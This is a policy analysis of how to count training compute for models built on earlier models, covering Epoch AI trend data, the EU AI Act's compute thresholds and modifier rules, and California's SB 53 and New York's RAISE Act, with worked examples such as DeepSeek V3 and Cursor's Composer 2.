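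The error can also be in the opposite direction. If the company had released the three updates after base A, at years 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, the fitted growth in lineage compute would be about 4.35-fold. Repeated points also make the result look more precise than it is, because the usual formulas treat them as independent evidence when they mostly reflect the same training run.

Epoch AI has dealt with related problems by excluding some models from statistical analysis. Its older guide describes a field for marking these entries, typically the smaller models in a family released together, so that one architecture would not be over-represented.

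When Epoch AI compared Chinese language models with others, it removed models that developers had "finetuned separately from another model", such as Med-PaLM, Google's medical version of PaLM, to avoid counting the same training compute twice. It started with the 2,233 models that had both a release date and a compute figure in a snapshot from 7 January 2025. After removing the fine-tuned models, it kept those that ranked in the top ten by compute in their group, Chinese or non-Chinese, when they were released. It then narrowed both groups to language and multimodal models, which left 49 Chinese models and 60 others. Since late 2021, training compute had grown 2.9-fold a year in the Chinese group and 4.8-fold a year in the other.

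The order of these steps matters because fine-tuned models would have taken places from models with their own bases if Epoch AI had picked the top ten first. By the totals in *Compute-intensive models*, TigerBot-70B ranked fourth among Chinese models on the day it came out, mainly because its total included Meta's training compute.

The filter only removes models that someone has recognised as fine-tuned, so a filter that relied on the base-model field would miss Qwen2.5-Coder. It can also remove a lot of new training. DeepSeek-Coder-V2's added compute is about three-quarters of what DeepSeek used for the whole of V2, and a trend that leaves out such models poorly reflects how much compute developers now put into existing bases. Apart from fine-tuning, the choice of sample also affected this comparison. Using only the largest model at each date, instead of the top ten, changed the growth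 rates to 3.1-fold for the Chinese group and 4.2-fold for the other.

### When the largest models share a base

Growth figures for the "frontier" usually cover the few models with the most training compute at a given date. Epoch AI now defines frontier models as those in the top five at release, while its *Data on AI Models* (2025) used the top ten. If the totals include inherited compute, one model family can take up most of the list.

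That happened in October 2022. By the totals in the 2025 copy, the top five after the release of U-PaLM and Flan-PaLM were the four PaLM models and FLAN 137B, which Google had fine-tuned from another of its models, LaMDA, so the list contained only two base runs. Giving each base one place, held by its most heavily trained descendant, would keep Minerva and FLAN 137B and add LG's EXAONE 1.0, Microsoft and NVIDIA's Megatron-Turing NLG, and Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 Titan. This change in counting alone would lower the geometric mean of the five totals from about 2.5 × 10²⁴ to 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

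A trend line that follows only the record holder is less sensitive to repeated releases, because an update moves it only by exceeding every earlier total. The line still depends on whether those totals include inherited compute. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about 5-fold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4-fold to 6-fold, and that the largest known run is Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Grok 4 inherits Grok 3's base, so it can set a record with any amount of further training if inherited compute counts, but would at best roughly tie with Grok 3 if only added compute counts.

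The database totals are not enough to determine how much compute xAI added. The 2025 copy gives Grok 3 a total of 4.64 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Subtracting that from Grok 4's total would leave less than 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Grok 4's own training, far below what xAI described. Epoch AI may have revised its estimate for Grok 3 since then, so subtracting totals from different copies of a database is unreliable.

DeepSeek's V3 line shows how each count affects a whole model family. Epoch AI's current site lists the original V3, its March 2025 update, V3.1 and V3.2-Exp (the experimental first release of V3.2) as separate models. Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-V3*, *DeepSeek-V3 (Mar 2025)* and *DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp* also give scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from more than 42 benchmarks. The compute figures below use the 6ND formula and leave out post-training. They are based on the assumptions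 that the March update changed only post-training and that V3.2-Exp had the same continued pretraining as V3.2.

| Model | Released | Capabilities index | Added compute (FLOP) | Lineage compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | December 2024 | 132 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| V3, March update | March 2025 | 136 | None in pretraining | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| V3.1 | August 2025 | 141 | 1.9 × 10²³ | 3.5 × 10²⁴ |
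| V3.2-Exp | September 2025 | 144 | 2.1 × 10²³ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |

The lineage totals add up to 13.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but the distinct training comes to 3.7 × 10²⁴. Over these four releases, lineage compute grows by about 15% a year, which would pull down any trend line fitted to all of them, and added compute falls to about a sixteenth of its starting value. With one point per base run, the family has a single point, in December 2024. DeepSeek's next larger base is V4-Pro in April 2026, at 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so base-run compute grows a little over 2-fold a year.

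The index rose by 12 points over the same nine months, while lineage compute rose by only 12%. A chart of capability against lineage compute would show a nearly vertical line, which a reader could attribute to a sudden improvement in DeepSeek's pretraining efficiency. But the March update gained 4 points and, on the assumption above, involved no new pretraining. The formula also leaves out any compute used in its post-training. For a family like this, a separate column for post-training compute would explain more of the chart than a better estimate of the base model's compute.

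## Applying the European Union's compute thresholds

The European Union's AI Act ties duties to a model's training compute, so a company that builds on an earlier model has to know what to count. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (18 July 2025) explain how the Commission applies the Act. The Commission normally treats a model trained with more than 10²³ FLOP as general-purpose if it can generate text or speech, or make images or video from text. If a model was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that it is among the most advanced and so carries systemic risk, roughly a risk of large-scale harm to the public or the EU market.

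The duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Providers of general-purpose models must document them, give information to companies that build on them, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, though open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. For a model with systemic risk, the provider must also notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The duties began on 2 August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers that breach them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

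The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Applying them to a model built from an earlier one means first working out the model's total training compute and then deciding which company is its provider.

### What the total includes

Recital 111 of the Act, part of the explanatory text that precedes its articles, extends the count to all activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment", such as pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Heim and Koessler argued instead for counting pretraining alone, because fine-tuning usually added little to the total and pretraining compute is easy to measure early.

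The case for counting only pretraining has weakened since Heim and Koessler made it in 2024. Post-training is now a substantial part of the training compute for models such as DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4, and a count that left it out would encourage developers to move more compute into it. The concern about timing remains, since a developer can't know the total before training ends. The Commission asks developers to estimate the total before the large pretraining run starts and to keep checking the estimate afterwards.

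In Annex A.1 of its guidelines, the European Commission says to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, and it applies this general rule to particular cases.

| Use of compute | Counts towards 10²⁵ FLOP? |
|---|---|
| Pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning of the model | Yes |
| Training of earlier weights that the developer merged or started from | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer discarded | Yes |
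| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training a parent model used in distillation | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers in reinforcement learning | No |
| Evaluations, and research that helped only through what people learned from it | No |

This is close to lineage compute plus the compute used to generate private training data. Annex A.1 has no rule for an ancestor shared by the models in a merge, but the natural reading is to count the ancestor's training once, because it happened only once.

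The entries for inherited weights and distillation conflict when the same model supplies the weights and acts as the teacher, as with Mistral's Ministral 3 models. The sensible reading is that the exclusion covers training that affects the new model only through a teacher's output. Otherwise, a developer could avoid counting a pruned model's inherited compute by using the parent as its teacher. In the earlier example of a 100-unit model pruned and retrained for 5 units, this would reduce the total from 105 units to 5, plus the compute used to run the teacher.

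The Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30%, whereas its April 2025 draft presumed an approximation valid only if it changed the result by less than 5%. An estimate of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP is therefore acceptable even if the true figure is as high as 1.17 × 10²⁵. Operations count equally in every number format, so training in a low-precision format doesn't reduce the total.

### Whether inherited compute counts towards 10²³ FLOP

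Annex A.1 defines training compute in two ways. The cumulative total described above is used for models with systemic risk and for deciding whether a model has systemic risk. For other models, training compute is the compute "directly contributing to parameter updates in the model". The Commission states the rule on inherited weights only for the cumulative total, so it is unclear whether the rule applies at the lower threshold.

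Either reading is possible. The parent's training updated the parameters that the new model started from, which favours including the parent's compute. But those updates took place in a different model, and the Commission could have repeated the rule if it wanted the rule to apply at both levels. Llemma 7B, the mathematics model at the end of the Llama 2 chain, exceeds 10²³ FLOP only if its inherited compute counts.

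Whether to count the earlier model's compute mainly affects small specialised models, because large models usually pass 10²³ FLOP on added compute alone. Many of these small models may fall outside the rules anyway. The threshold is only indicative, and a model that can perform only a narrow set of tasks is not general-purpose, however much compute was used to train it.

### Later training by the same developer

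Under section 2.2 of the guidelines, a model's life begins with its large pretraining run. Any later work on the model by the provider, or by someone else on its behalf, is part of the same model. DeepSeek's V3, V3.1 and V3.2 therefore count as one model, while V4 is a separate model because DeepSeek trained it from random weights.

The developer must keep a running total across all such updates. If the total reaches 10²⁵ FLOP, or the developer learns that it will, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks. An update can therefore trigger systemic-risk duties long after the first release.

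Treating updates as one model can also give a developer more time. Providers of models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and the Commission applies this deadline to "such models throughout their entire lifecycle". V3 came out in December 2024, so V3.2 appears to have the later deadline even though DeepSeek released it after the duties began.

The guidelines don't specify how to count compute across separate branches. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, then makes three releases from it, training each with another 5 × 10²³ FLOP. Each release has a lineage compute of 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but the three together used 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP, counting the base model once. If all three count as the same model, one could argue that the larger figure applies. The smaller figure fits the purpose of the threshold better, because no single set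 of weights received more than 10²⁵ FLOP of training.

### When another company modifies the model

In section 3.2, the Commission addresses downstream modifiers, which are companies that change a model someone else developed. They become providers only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion is that the modification uses more than one third of the original model's training compute. News reports often give shares of a model's total compute instead, and on that measure the threshold is one quarter of the new total.

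The Commission gives three reasons for expecting duties at that point. Authorities and the companies that use the modified model may need to know how it differs from the original. A modification on this scale has probably used a lot of data, which raises copyright questions. And if the original already carried systemic risk, its developer could not reasonably have foreseen how such a large modification would change that risk.

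The Commission chose a relative threshold so that the rule would treat large and small models equally. Training a larger model on the same data takes more compute, so a fixed threshold would catch modifications of large models sooner. The 6ND formula shows how the relative rule avoids this. If the original has N parameters and D training tokens, and the modifier trains it on d more tokens, the ratio is

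6Nd / 6ND = d / D

The number of parameters cancels out, so the rule compares only token counts. This achieves the equal treatment the Commission wanted, but the result now depends on how many tokens the original model was trained on. Annex A.3 includes a model with 2.5 billion parameters and 12 trillion training tokens, and another with 600 million parameters and 36 trillion tokens. Training each on 5 trillion more tokens would be a 42% modification of the larger model but a 14% modification of the smaller one, so only the company that modified the larger model would become a provider.

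Research on inherited compute partly supports this difference. Liew and Kato found that longer-trained models learn more slowly from each new token, so changing them may take more data. But Springer and colleagues found that longer training can make a model more fragile when a developer fine-tunes it. Neither result implies a particular fraction, and the Commission cites no experiment to justify one third. Pistillo and Villalobos did base their proposal of 15% on a calculation, though a shaky one.

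The criterion excludes most known modifications. AI Singapore made SEA-LION V3 70B by adding about 1% to the training compute of Llama 3.1 70B. Tigerobo made TigerBot-70B by adding about 25% to Llama 2 70B's compute, still below the limit. The European Commission expects few modifications to qualify at present and calls the criterion "primarily forward-looking".

It can also be unclear who made a modification, for instance when a customer fine-tunes a model through the original developer's online service. The Commission decides such cases individually and says that control over the model's weights may be an important factor.

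### When the original's compute is unknown

Many developers don't publish their training compute. If a modifier can't be expected to know the figure and can't estimate it either, a fixed threshold applies instead:

- If the original model carries systemic risk, the threshold is one third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.
- For any other general-purpose model, it is one third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP.

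These are normally the lowest thresholds the original could have had. A general-purpose model without systemic risk is usually trained with between 10²³ and 10²⁵ FLOP, so a third of its compute would be at least 3.3 × 10²² FLOP. A modifier that doesn't know the original's compute is therefore more likely to become a provider than one that does, and has good reason to look for the figure. If the original is an open model with published parameter and token counts, the modifier can estimate its compute in a minute.

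### What a modifier has to do

A modifier that becomes the provider of an ordinary general-purpose model has duties only for its own changes. Its documentation must describe the modification, and its copyright policy and data summary need to cover only the data it used for the modification. A modifier based outside the EU may also have to appoint a representative in the EU.

These limits don't apply to systemic risk. If the original model posed systemic risk and the modifier exceeds the one-third threshold, the Commission presumes that the new model poses it too. The modifier must then notify the Commission and meet all the duties for such models. The European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025), the April draft, likewise proposed that the modifier assess the modified model's risks anew, using whatever information was available about the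 original.

### Three modifications of the same model

Suppose a company has trained a general-purpose model with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below the threshold for systemic risk. The table shows what happens if the company or another firm trains it further.

| Modification | Share of original | New total (FLOP) | July 2025 guidelines | April 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original developer adds 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 37.5% | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | Developer has systemic-risk duties for the same model | Developer has systemic-risk duties, and documents the result as a separate model |
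| Another firm adds 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 37.5% | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | Firm becomes provider, with systemic-risk duties | Firm becomes provider, with systemic-risk duties |
| Another firm adds 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 31% | 1.05 × 10²⁵ | Firm does not meet the criterion for a provider | Firm becomes provider, with systemic-risk duties |

When the original developer does the training, the result follows directly from section 2.2. When another firm adds 37.5% to the original compute, reaching that result takes an extra step. The firm is now the provider of a model that started from existing weights, so under Annex A.1 its total includes the original 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That total exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, so the Act's ordinary presumption applies. The passage on systemic risk in section 3.2 does not apply, because the original model did not already carry systemic risk.

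The 31% modification brings the model's total above 10²⁵ FLOP, but the firm that modified it used less than one third of the original model's compute. The original developer isn't responsible either, because its own model is still at 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and it had no part in the further training. If the one-third criterion decides who is responsible, nobody has to assess the modified model's systemic risk, even though the Act presumes that risk exists.

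The April draft covered this case explicitly. A modifier would have become the provider of a model with systemic risk if the original and added compute together exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP and the modifier knew the original's compute or could reasonably be expected to know it. The European Commission explained that the original model would not have had a systemic-risk assessment, so the modified model's risks would otherwise go unexamined. The final guidelines dropped this rule without giving a reason.

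The firm could still be held responsible. The one-third criterion is only indicative, and the Commission's underlying test is whether the model has changed significantly. Crossing the Act's threshold for presuming systemic risk is arguably a significant change. The Act also defines a provider as whoever develops a model and markets it under their own name, and a court could apply that definition regardless of the guidelines. The firm could reply that it relied on the Commission's published criterion. The gap is therefore mainly in the guidelines, and the Commission could close it without changing the Act.

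The outcome also depends on whether the firm can learn or estimate the original model's compute. If it can't, the fallback threshold of 3.3 × 10²² FLOP applies. The firm's modification used 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 75 times that threshold, so the firm would become a provider. With a modification this size, it would also be hard to rule out a total above 10²⁵ FLOP. Not knowing the original's compute could have excused the firm under the April draft, but under the final guidelines it removes the firm's main defence.

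The permitted error is also too large to distinguish 31% from 33%. If both compute figures can be off by 30%, an estimated share of 31% could correspond to a true share anywhere from 17% to 58%. A firm this close to the limit should record how it estimated each figure and shouldn't assume that a result of 31% puts it below the limit.

The draft's condition also had a drawback, because it could have imposed the full set of systemic-risk duties on a small company for a routine fine-tune. If the original model had 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the company added 1.1 × 10²³, or 1.1%, the total would just exceed 10²⁵. Merging creates the same problem without any further training. If two specialist models share a base of 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and each received another 1.5 × 10²⁴, their average has a total of 1.1 × 10²⁵. A hobbyist could produce it on a workstation, and making that person responsible for systemic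 risk would serve little purpose.

### The original model in a chain of modifications

The one-third criterion assumes one original model and one modifier. Suppose company A trains a model with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Company B adds 1.9 × 10²⁴, or 32% of the original compute, so it doesn't become a provider. Company C then adds 2.6 × 10²⁴ to B's version, for a total of 1.05 × 10²⁵. Whether C becomes a provider depends on which model counts as the original and how much compute counts toward that model.

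| Original used for the comparison | Its compute (FLOP) | C's addition as a share |
|---|---|---|
| A's model | 6 × 10²⁴ | 43% |
| B's model, including what it inherited | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 32.9% |
| B's model, counting only B's training | 1.9 × 10²⁴ | 137% |

The most literal reading uses B's model, because that is the one C modified. The lowest figure for that model's compute relies on the definition of training compute for models without systemic risk, which is unclear. Including the compute that B's model inherited is more sensible, since otherwise someone could become a provider by lightly fine-tuning a lightly fine-tuned model.

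On that reading, however, a series of companies can each stay below one third while the total keeps growing. Each step can multiply the total by almost 4/3, so eight steps can raise it nearly tenfold without anyone becoming a new provider. A better rule would measure from the last model that had a provider, here A's, and add up all the training since then. B and C together added 75%, so C would become the provider. But C would then be responsible for changes it didn't make and may know little about. The limit on a modifier's duties could partly solve this if C had to document only its own data.

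When one developer made several models in the chain, all its later training belongs to the same model. The original model is therefore the latest version, and its compute includes that of every earlier stage.

### Composer 2

Cursor's Composer 2 is a rare public case of a modification far above the one-third threshold. Cursor launched it in March 2026 without naming the base model. According to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*, a developer routed Cursor's traffic through his own server and found a model name containing "kimi-k2p5". Cursor then confirmed that it had built Composer 2 from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

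Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, said that "~1/4 of the compute spent on the final model came from the base", in a post that Digital Applied (2026) quotes. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) describes the quarter as a share of pretraining, but Robinson referred to compute. By his figure, Cursor added about three times the original model's compute, which is nine times the one-third limit. Cursor has not published the operation counts, and Robinson may have meant chip time. Even so, Cursor would fall below the limit only if his figure overstated the ratio of added to original compute about ninefold.

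A narrow definition of training compute wouldn't change that result. In reinforcement learning, generating a token takes about 2N operations and training on it takes about 6N. If all of Cursor's training had been reinforcement learning and the Commission didn't count token generation, the added compute would fall by about a quarter but would still be more than twice the original model's compute.

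Whether Composer 2 exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP is less certain, because its total depends on Kimi K2.5's. Digital Applied reports that Kimi K2, K2.5's predecessor, was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. With 32 billion active parameters, that is 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If K2.5's total were no higher, Composer 2's would be about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Kimi K2.5 probably used more compute than Kimi K2. BestHub's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5* describes a chart that attributes 7.5% of the newer Composer 2.5's compute to Kimi K2, 7.5% to Kimi K2.5 and 85% to Cursor. The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks* also reports the 85%. If K2.5's own training used as much compute as K2's, the two total about 6.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That puts Composer 2 at about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and Composer 2.5 at about 4.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

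| Model | Assumed base compute (FLOP) | Cursor's share of total | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2, lower estimate | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 75% | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| Composer 2, higher estimate | 6.0 × 10²⁴ | 75% | 2.4 × 10²⁵ |
| Composer 2.5 | 6.0 × 10²⁴ | 85% | 4.0 × 10²⁵ |

On these figures, Composer 2 probably passed the threshold, although its base did not. But if "about a quarter" meant 30%, the lower estimate would fall to 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below the threshold.

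Kimi K2 and K2.5 come from the same developer, so the original model in this chain is K2.5, and its compute includes both stages. Cursor built Composer 2.5 directly from the Kimi checkpoint, so Composer 2 is not part of its lineage. It is less clear whether the two Composer models count as one model under section 2.2. Under that section, a model's life starts with the large pretraining run, which Moonshot carried out. The section gives no starting point for a modifier that becomes a provider.

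Cursor could argue that Composer 2 isn't general-purpose and so falls outside these rules. According to The Decoder, Cursor co-founder Aman Sanger told Bloomberg that the company had trained the model only on code and that it "won't be able to write poems". The April draft would have helped this argument, because one of its examples was a model trained only on code, whose developer might show that it could do only a narrow set of tasks. The July guidelines dropped that example, and a footnote in them says that text includes code.

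Cursor's documentation also weakens the argument. It calls the data mix for continued pretraining "code-dominated" rather than pure code, and lists answering questions and writing plans among the model's uses. Composer 2 started from a general model that can process images and video. Training compute doesn't measure how much of that breadth Composer 2 kept, but tests on tasks other than programming could.

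If Composer 2 is general-purpose and exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, and Cursor offers it in the EU, Cursor has the systemic-risk duties as its provider. Cursor could still argue to the Commission that the model is less capable than the most advanced models. It would have to prove this, though it advertised "frontier-level coding intelligence" at the launch.

### Tests based on behaviour or risk

The Commission uses the one-third criterion as a proxy for whether a modification changed the model significantly, but compute is an unreliable guide to that. DeepSeek's March 2025 update raised V3's score on Epoch AI's capabilities index by 4 points, apparently without any new pretraining. In the experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues, doubling a model's training without replay left its average loss unchanged.

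Another study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre proposes looking at changes in behaviour instead. The simplest such test would compare the original and modified models' results on the same tasks. It could identify a small fine-tune that changed behaviour a lot and exclude a long training run that changed it little. It would also work when nobody knows the original's compute, provided the modifier can run both models.

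Deciding which changes matter is difficult because a model can give very different answers without becoming more capable or more dangerous. A test for regulation would have to measure abilities relevant to the Act, such as those that could help someone cause serious harm, and allow for normal variation between runs. In April 2025 the European Commission considered benchmarks "still too immature" to decide which models are general-purpose. The July guidelines leave open the possibility of using them later.

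An Oxford paper proposes using compute to decide which modifications to examine, and then basing the modifier's duties on whether the risk has changed. In the cases above, a total over 10²⁵ FLOP could trigger a check even when the modifier added less than one third. The firm that added 31% would have to examine what its training had changed, while the small company that added 1.1% could probably show quickly that its fine-tune had not changed the risk.

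This would close the gap without giving every minor modifier the full set of duties, but a company would need to do some risk assessment to learn whether it had to do a full one, and it would have an interest in finding no change. The Act already handles a similar problem for developers whose models exceed 10²⁵ FLOP. They have to notify the Commission, and they can include benchmark results and other evidence that their model isn't among the most advanced. If this procedure also applied to modifiers whose total compute exceeds the threshold, the company would have to prove its case to the Commission, which would make the decision.

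## Applying compute thresholds in United States law

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that place safety and transparency duties on developers of very large AI models. California's law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026, and the other two take effect on 1 January 2027. All three set the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the European Union's threshold for systemic risk. They also add the compute of later training to that of the original run, so a model's total is close to its lineage compute. They are less clear about which company has the duties when one trains another's model further.

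### The two definitions in SB 53

California's SB 53 applies to frontier models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to the text in AGORA, an archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), the count includes the original training run, later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and "other material modifications the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". Unlike the EU guidelines, the clause doesn't mention compute used to generate private training data, so the same model may have a lower total in California than in the EU.

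The duties fall on frontier developers. A frontier developer is a person who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model "with respect to which the person has used ..." enough computing power to meet the technical specifications for a frontier model.

Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. It must also report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. A large frontier developer, meaning one that together with its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks and summarise its risk assessments. *SB 53* (2025), by the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses, describes a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation for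 large frontier developers only.

### Fine-tuning another company's model

Suppose one company trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and another fine-tunes it with 10²³ FLOP, or 0.05% as much. The counting clause includes the original run without specifying who carried it out, so the fine-tuned model appears to be a frontier model. Whether the second company is a frontier developer is less clear.

On a broad reading, it is. Fine-tuning is a kind of training, so the firm has trained a frontier model. The condition about compute refers to the technical specifications for a frontier model, which include the original run. A reader made a similar argument in a comment on Out of Control's *More on SB 53*, a newsletter post written before the bill passed, asking why someone who fine-tunes a model wouldn't have to count the original training.

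On a narrow reading, the firm must have used that much compute itself, because the condition refers to compute "the person has used". This firm used only 10²³ FLOP. The post in Out of Control takes this view and concludes that companies that fine-tune someone else's model have no duties under the bill.

The narrow reading fits the wording better. On the broad reading, anyone who had trained a frontier model would meet the compute condition, so the condition would add nothing. Courts usually avoid interpretations that leave part of a law without effect. A supporter of the broad reading could reply that the condition is there for unfinished models, whose final compute isn't yet known, but that would explain only the words "intends to use", not "has used". The counting clause still has a purpose on the narrow reading, because it requires a developer to add up the compute from its own successive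 training runs.

But the narrow reading leaves a gap when neither company passes the threshold alone.

| Original model (FLOP) | Second firm adds (FLOP) | Total (FLOP) | Second firm on the broad reading | Second firm on the narrow reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10²⁶ | 10²³ | 2.001 × 10²⁶ | Frontier developer | No duties |
| 8 × 10²⁵ | 4 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Frontier developer | No duties |
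| 8 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 1.9 × 10²⁶ | Frontier developer | Frontier developer |

In the second case, the original developer has no duties either, because its own model is below the threshold. The resulting model is a frontier model, but no one counts as its frontier developer. The EU guidelines have a similar gap for a modifier that adds less than one third. A company might create this gap on purpose by dividing a training run between two subsidiaries, since SB 53 combines the revenue of affiliates but not their compute. A court might still treat the subsidiaries as one developer.

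The broad reading has a different drawback, which is that it could cover many companies that only fine-tune models. *Out of Control* cites a count of about 9,100 American companies with sales above $500 million in 2024. Hardly any of them train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but many could fine-tune one. On the broad reading, a bank that did so would become a large frontier developer and would have to publish a framework for catastrophic risks.

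The strongest policy argument for including such a company is that a little fine-tuning can undo the original developer's safety training, for example by making a model willing to answer questions about chemical weapons. But compute is a poor measure of that danger, because a bank that adapts a model to its own paperwork may use as much compute as someone who removes the model's safeguards.

Even on the broad reading, a light fine-tune might not require a transparency report. If the fine-tune counts as a version of an existing frontier model, the firm must publish a report only if that version is "substantially modified". SB 53 doesn't define that term, but it requires large frontier developers to explain in their frameworks how they decide when a modification is substantial.

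The original developer's position is clearer. The duty to update a transparency report applies when a frontier developer deploys a modified version of a model, and here the other firm deploys it. That weighs against the warning in Out of Control that the original developer might have to update its report whenever a stranger modifies its model, possibly without its knowledge. As the post suggests, the legislature could have removed any doubt with one sentence.

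### What legislative analyses and lawyers say

Analyses written for legislators mostly support the narrow reading. *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis for the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes a frontier developer as someone who has trained or plans to train a frontier model and "has access to the level of compute required". This treats the developer's own resources as a separate condition. Taken literally, though, the description would include a large cloud company that has the required compute but used only a tiny part of its capacity to fine-tune another developer's model.

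The Senate analysis quotes a statement from the office of Scott Wiener, the bill's author, that SB 53 applies only to companies that have trained a model with 10²⁶ operations and spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training. The Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, wrote that it would place no burden on smaller companies. Both statements fit the narrow reading, but they are weaker evidence about the final wording because they describe an earlier version of the bill, in which the Attorney General could adjust its scope. Amendments in September 2025 removed that power.

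The findings at the start of the enacted law are better evidence of its purpose. The legislature wanted to address the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". That is a reason to exclude a small firm that fine-tunes a model, but a weaker reason to exclude a large company that does the same.

Legal commentators are divided, and few of them discuss the condition on the developer's own compute.

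- Glassman, in *California's SB 53*, describes the law as covering any company with more than $500 million in revenue that trains, fine-tunes or deploys a frontier model. This goes beyond even the broad reading, because a company that only deploys a model hasn't trained one.
- Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes the threshold as cumulative across training and later modifications, and defines frontier developers as those that trained such a model or started to.
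- JD Supra's *California SB 53*, a compliance guide, recommends that companies list every foundation model they have trained, fine-tuned or modified and estimate its cumulative compute.

The compliance guide's advice is sensible on either reading, but companies should record both the cumulative compute for each model and the compute they used themselves. They need the cumulative total to tell whether the model is a frontier model, and their own figure to tell whether they can rely on the narrow reading.

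### California's review of the definitions

The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, a web page for public comments on the law, reproduces both definitions without explaining how they apply to another company's model. The department accepted comments until 1 June 2026. It cannot change the definitions itself, but by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, it must recommend to the legislature whether to change them.

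The law requires the department to consider, among other things, whether a person can tell before training starts that the law will apply, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can check the result. The narrow reading does well on the first two because a firm can plan and measure its own compute, but may have no way to learn the compute of a closed model it wants to fine-tune. Neither reading makes outside checks easy, since companies often publish neither figure.

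One possible amendment would keep the narrow reading for small modifications but impose duties on a firm whose training takes a model over the threshold for the first time. This would close the gap in the second case above. The amendment would need to set a minimum amount of added compute, because otherwise a firm could become a frontier developer by adding 0.1% to a model just below the threshold.

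### When a developer updates its own model

Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, releases it, and a year later continues training it with another 2 × 10²⁵, for a total of 1.1 × 10²⁶. Both readings lead to the same result because the developer did all the training. The counting clause adds the two runs together, and the developer has itself used more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

The duties can begin before the update is finished, because a person who has started training and intends to use enough compute is already a frontier developer. If the developer plans for the update to pass the threshold, it becomes a frontier developer when that training begins. If it first planned to stop at 9.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, it becomes a frontier developer when it decides to continue past the threshold.

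The updated model is probably a new frontier model under the law, because the earlier version was below the threshold and so was not an "existing frontier model". A developer that adds 10²⁴ FLOP to a model of 9.95 × 10²⁵ FLOP brings the total to 1.005 × 10²⁶ and must publish a transparency report, even though the update changes the model very little. Once the model is above the threshold, later updates require a new report only if they modify it substantially.

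Like the EU guidelines, SB 53 has no explicit rule for several releases that branch from one base model. Its definition refers to the compute used to train a model, so the better reading is again to count each release separately, adding the compute used for its further training to the compute used to train the base.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally treated derived models differently. According to JD Supra, the version the governor first signed covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost above $100 million. It also covered smaller models made from them by knowledge distillation, if the compute for the smaller model cost more than $5 million.

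An earlier version of the bill, published by the New York State Senate, defined distillation as using a larger model or its output to train a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities". But the bill's duties applied only to large developers, defined as those that had spent over $100 million in total on training frontier models. A start-up that spent $6 million distilling a rival's model would therefore have had no duties unless it had also spent heavily on other frontier models. The distillation rule mainly prevented large companies from leaving out their own smaller models.

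Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that aligned the Act with California's law, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. The current text, in New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its counting clause and definition of a frontier developer match California's almost word for word, so it can be read in the same two ways.

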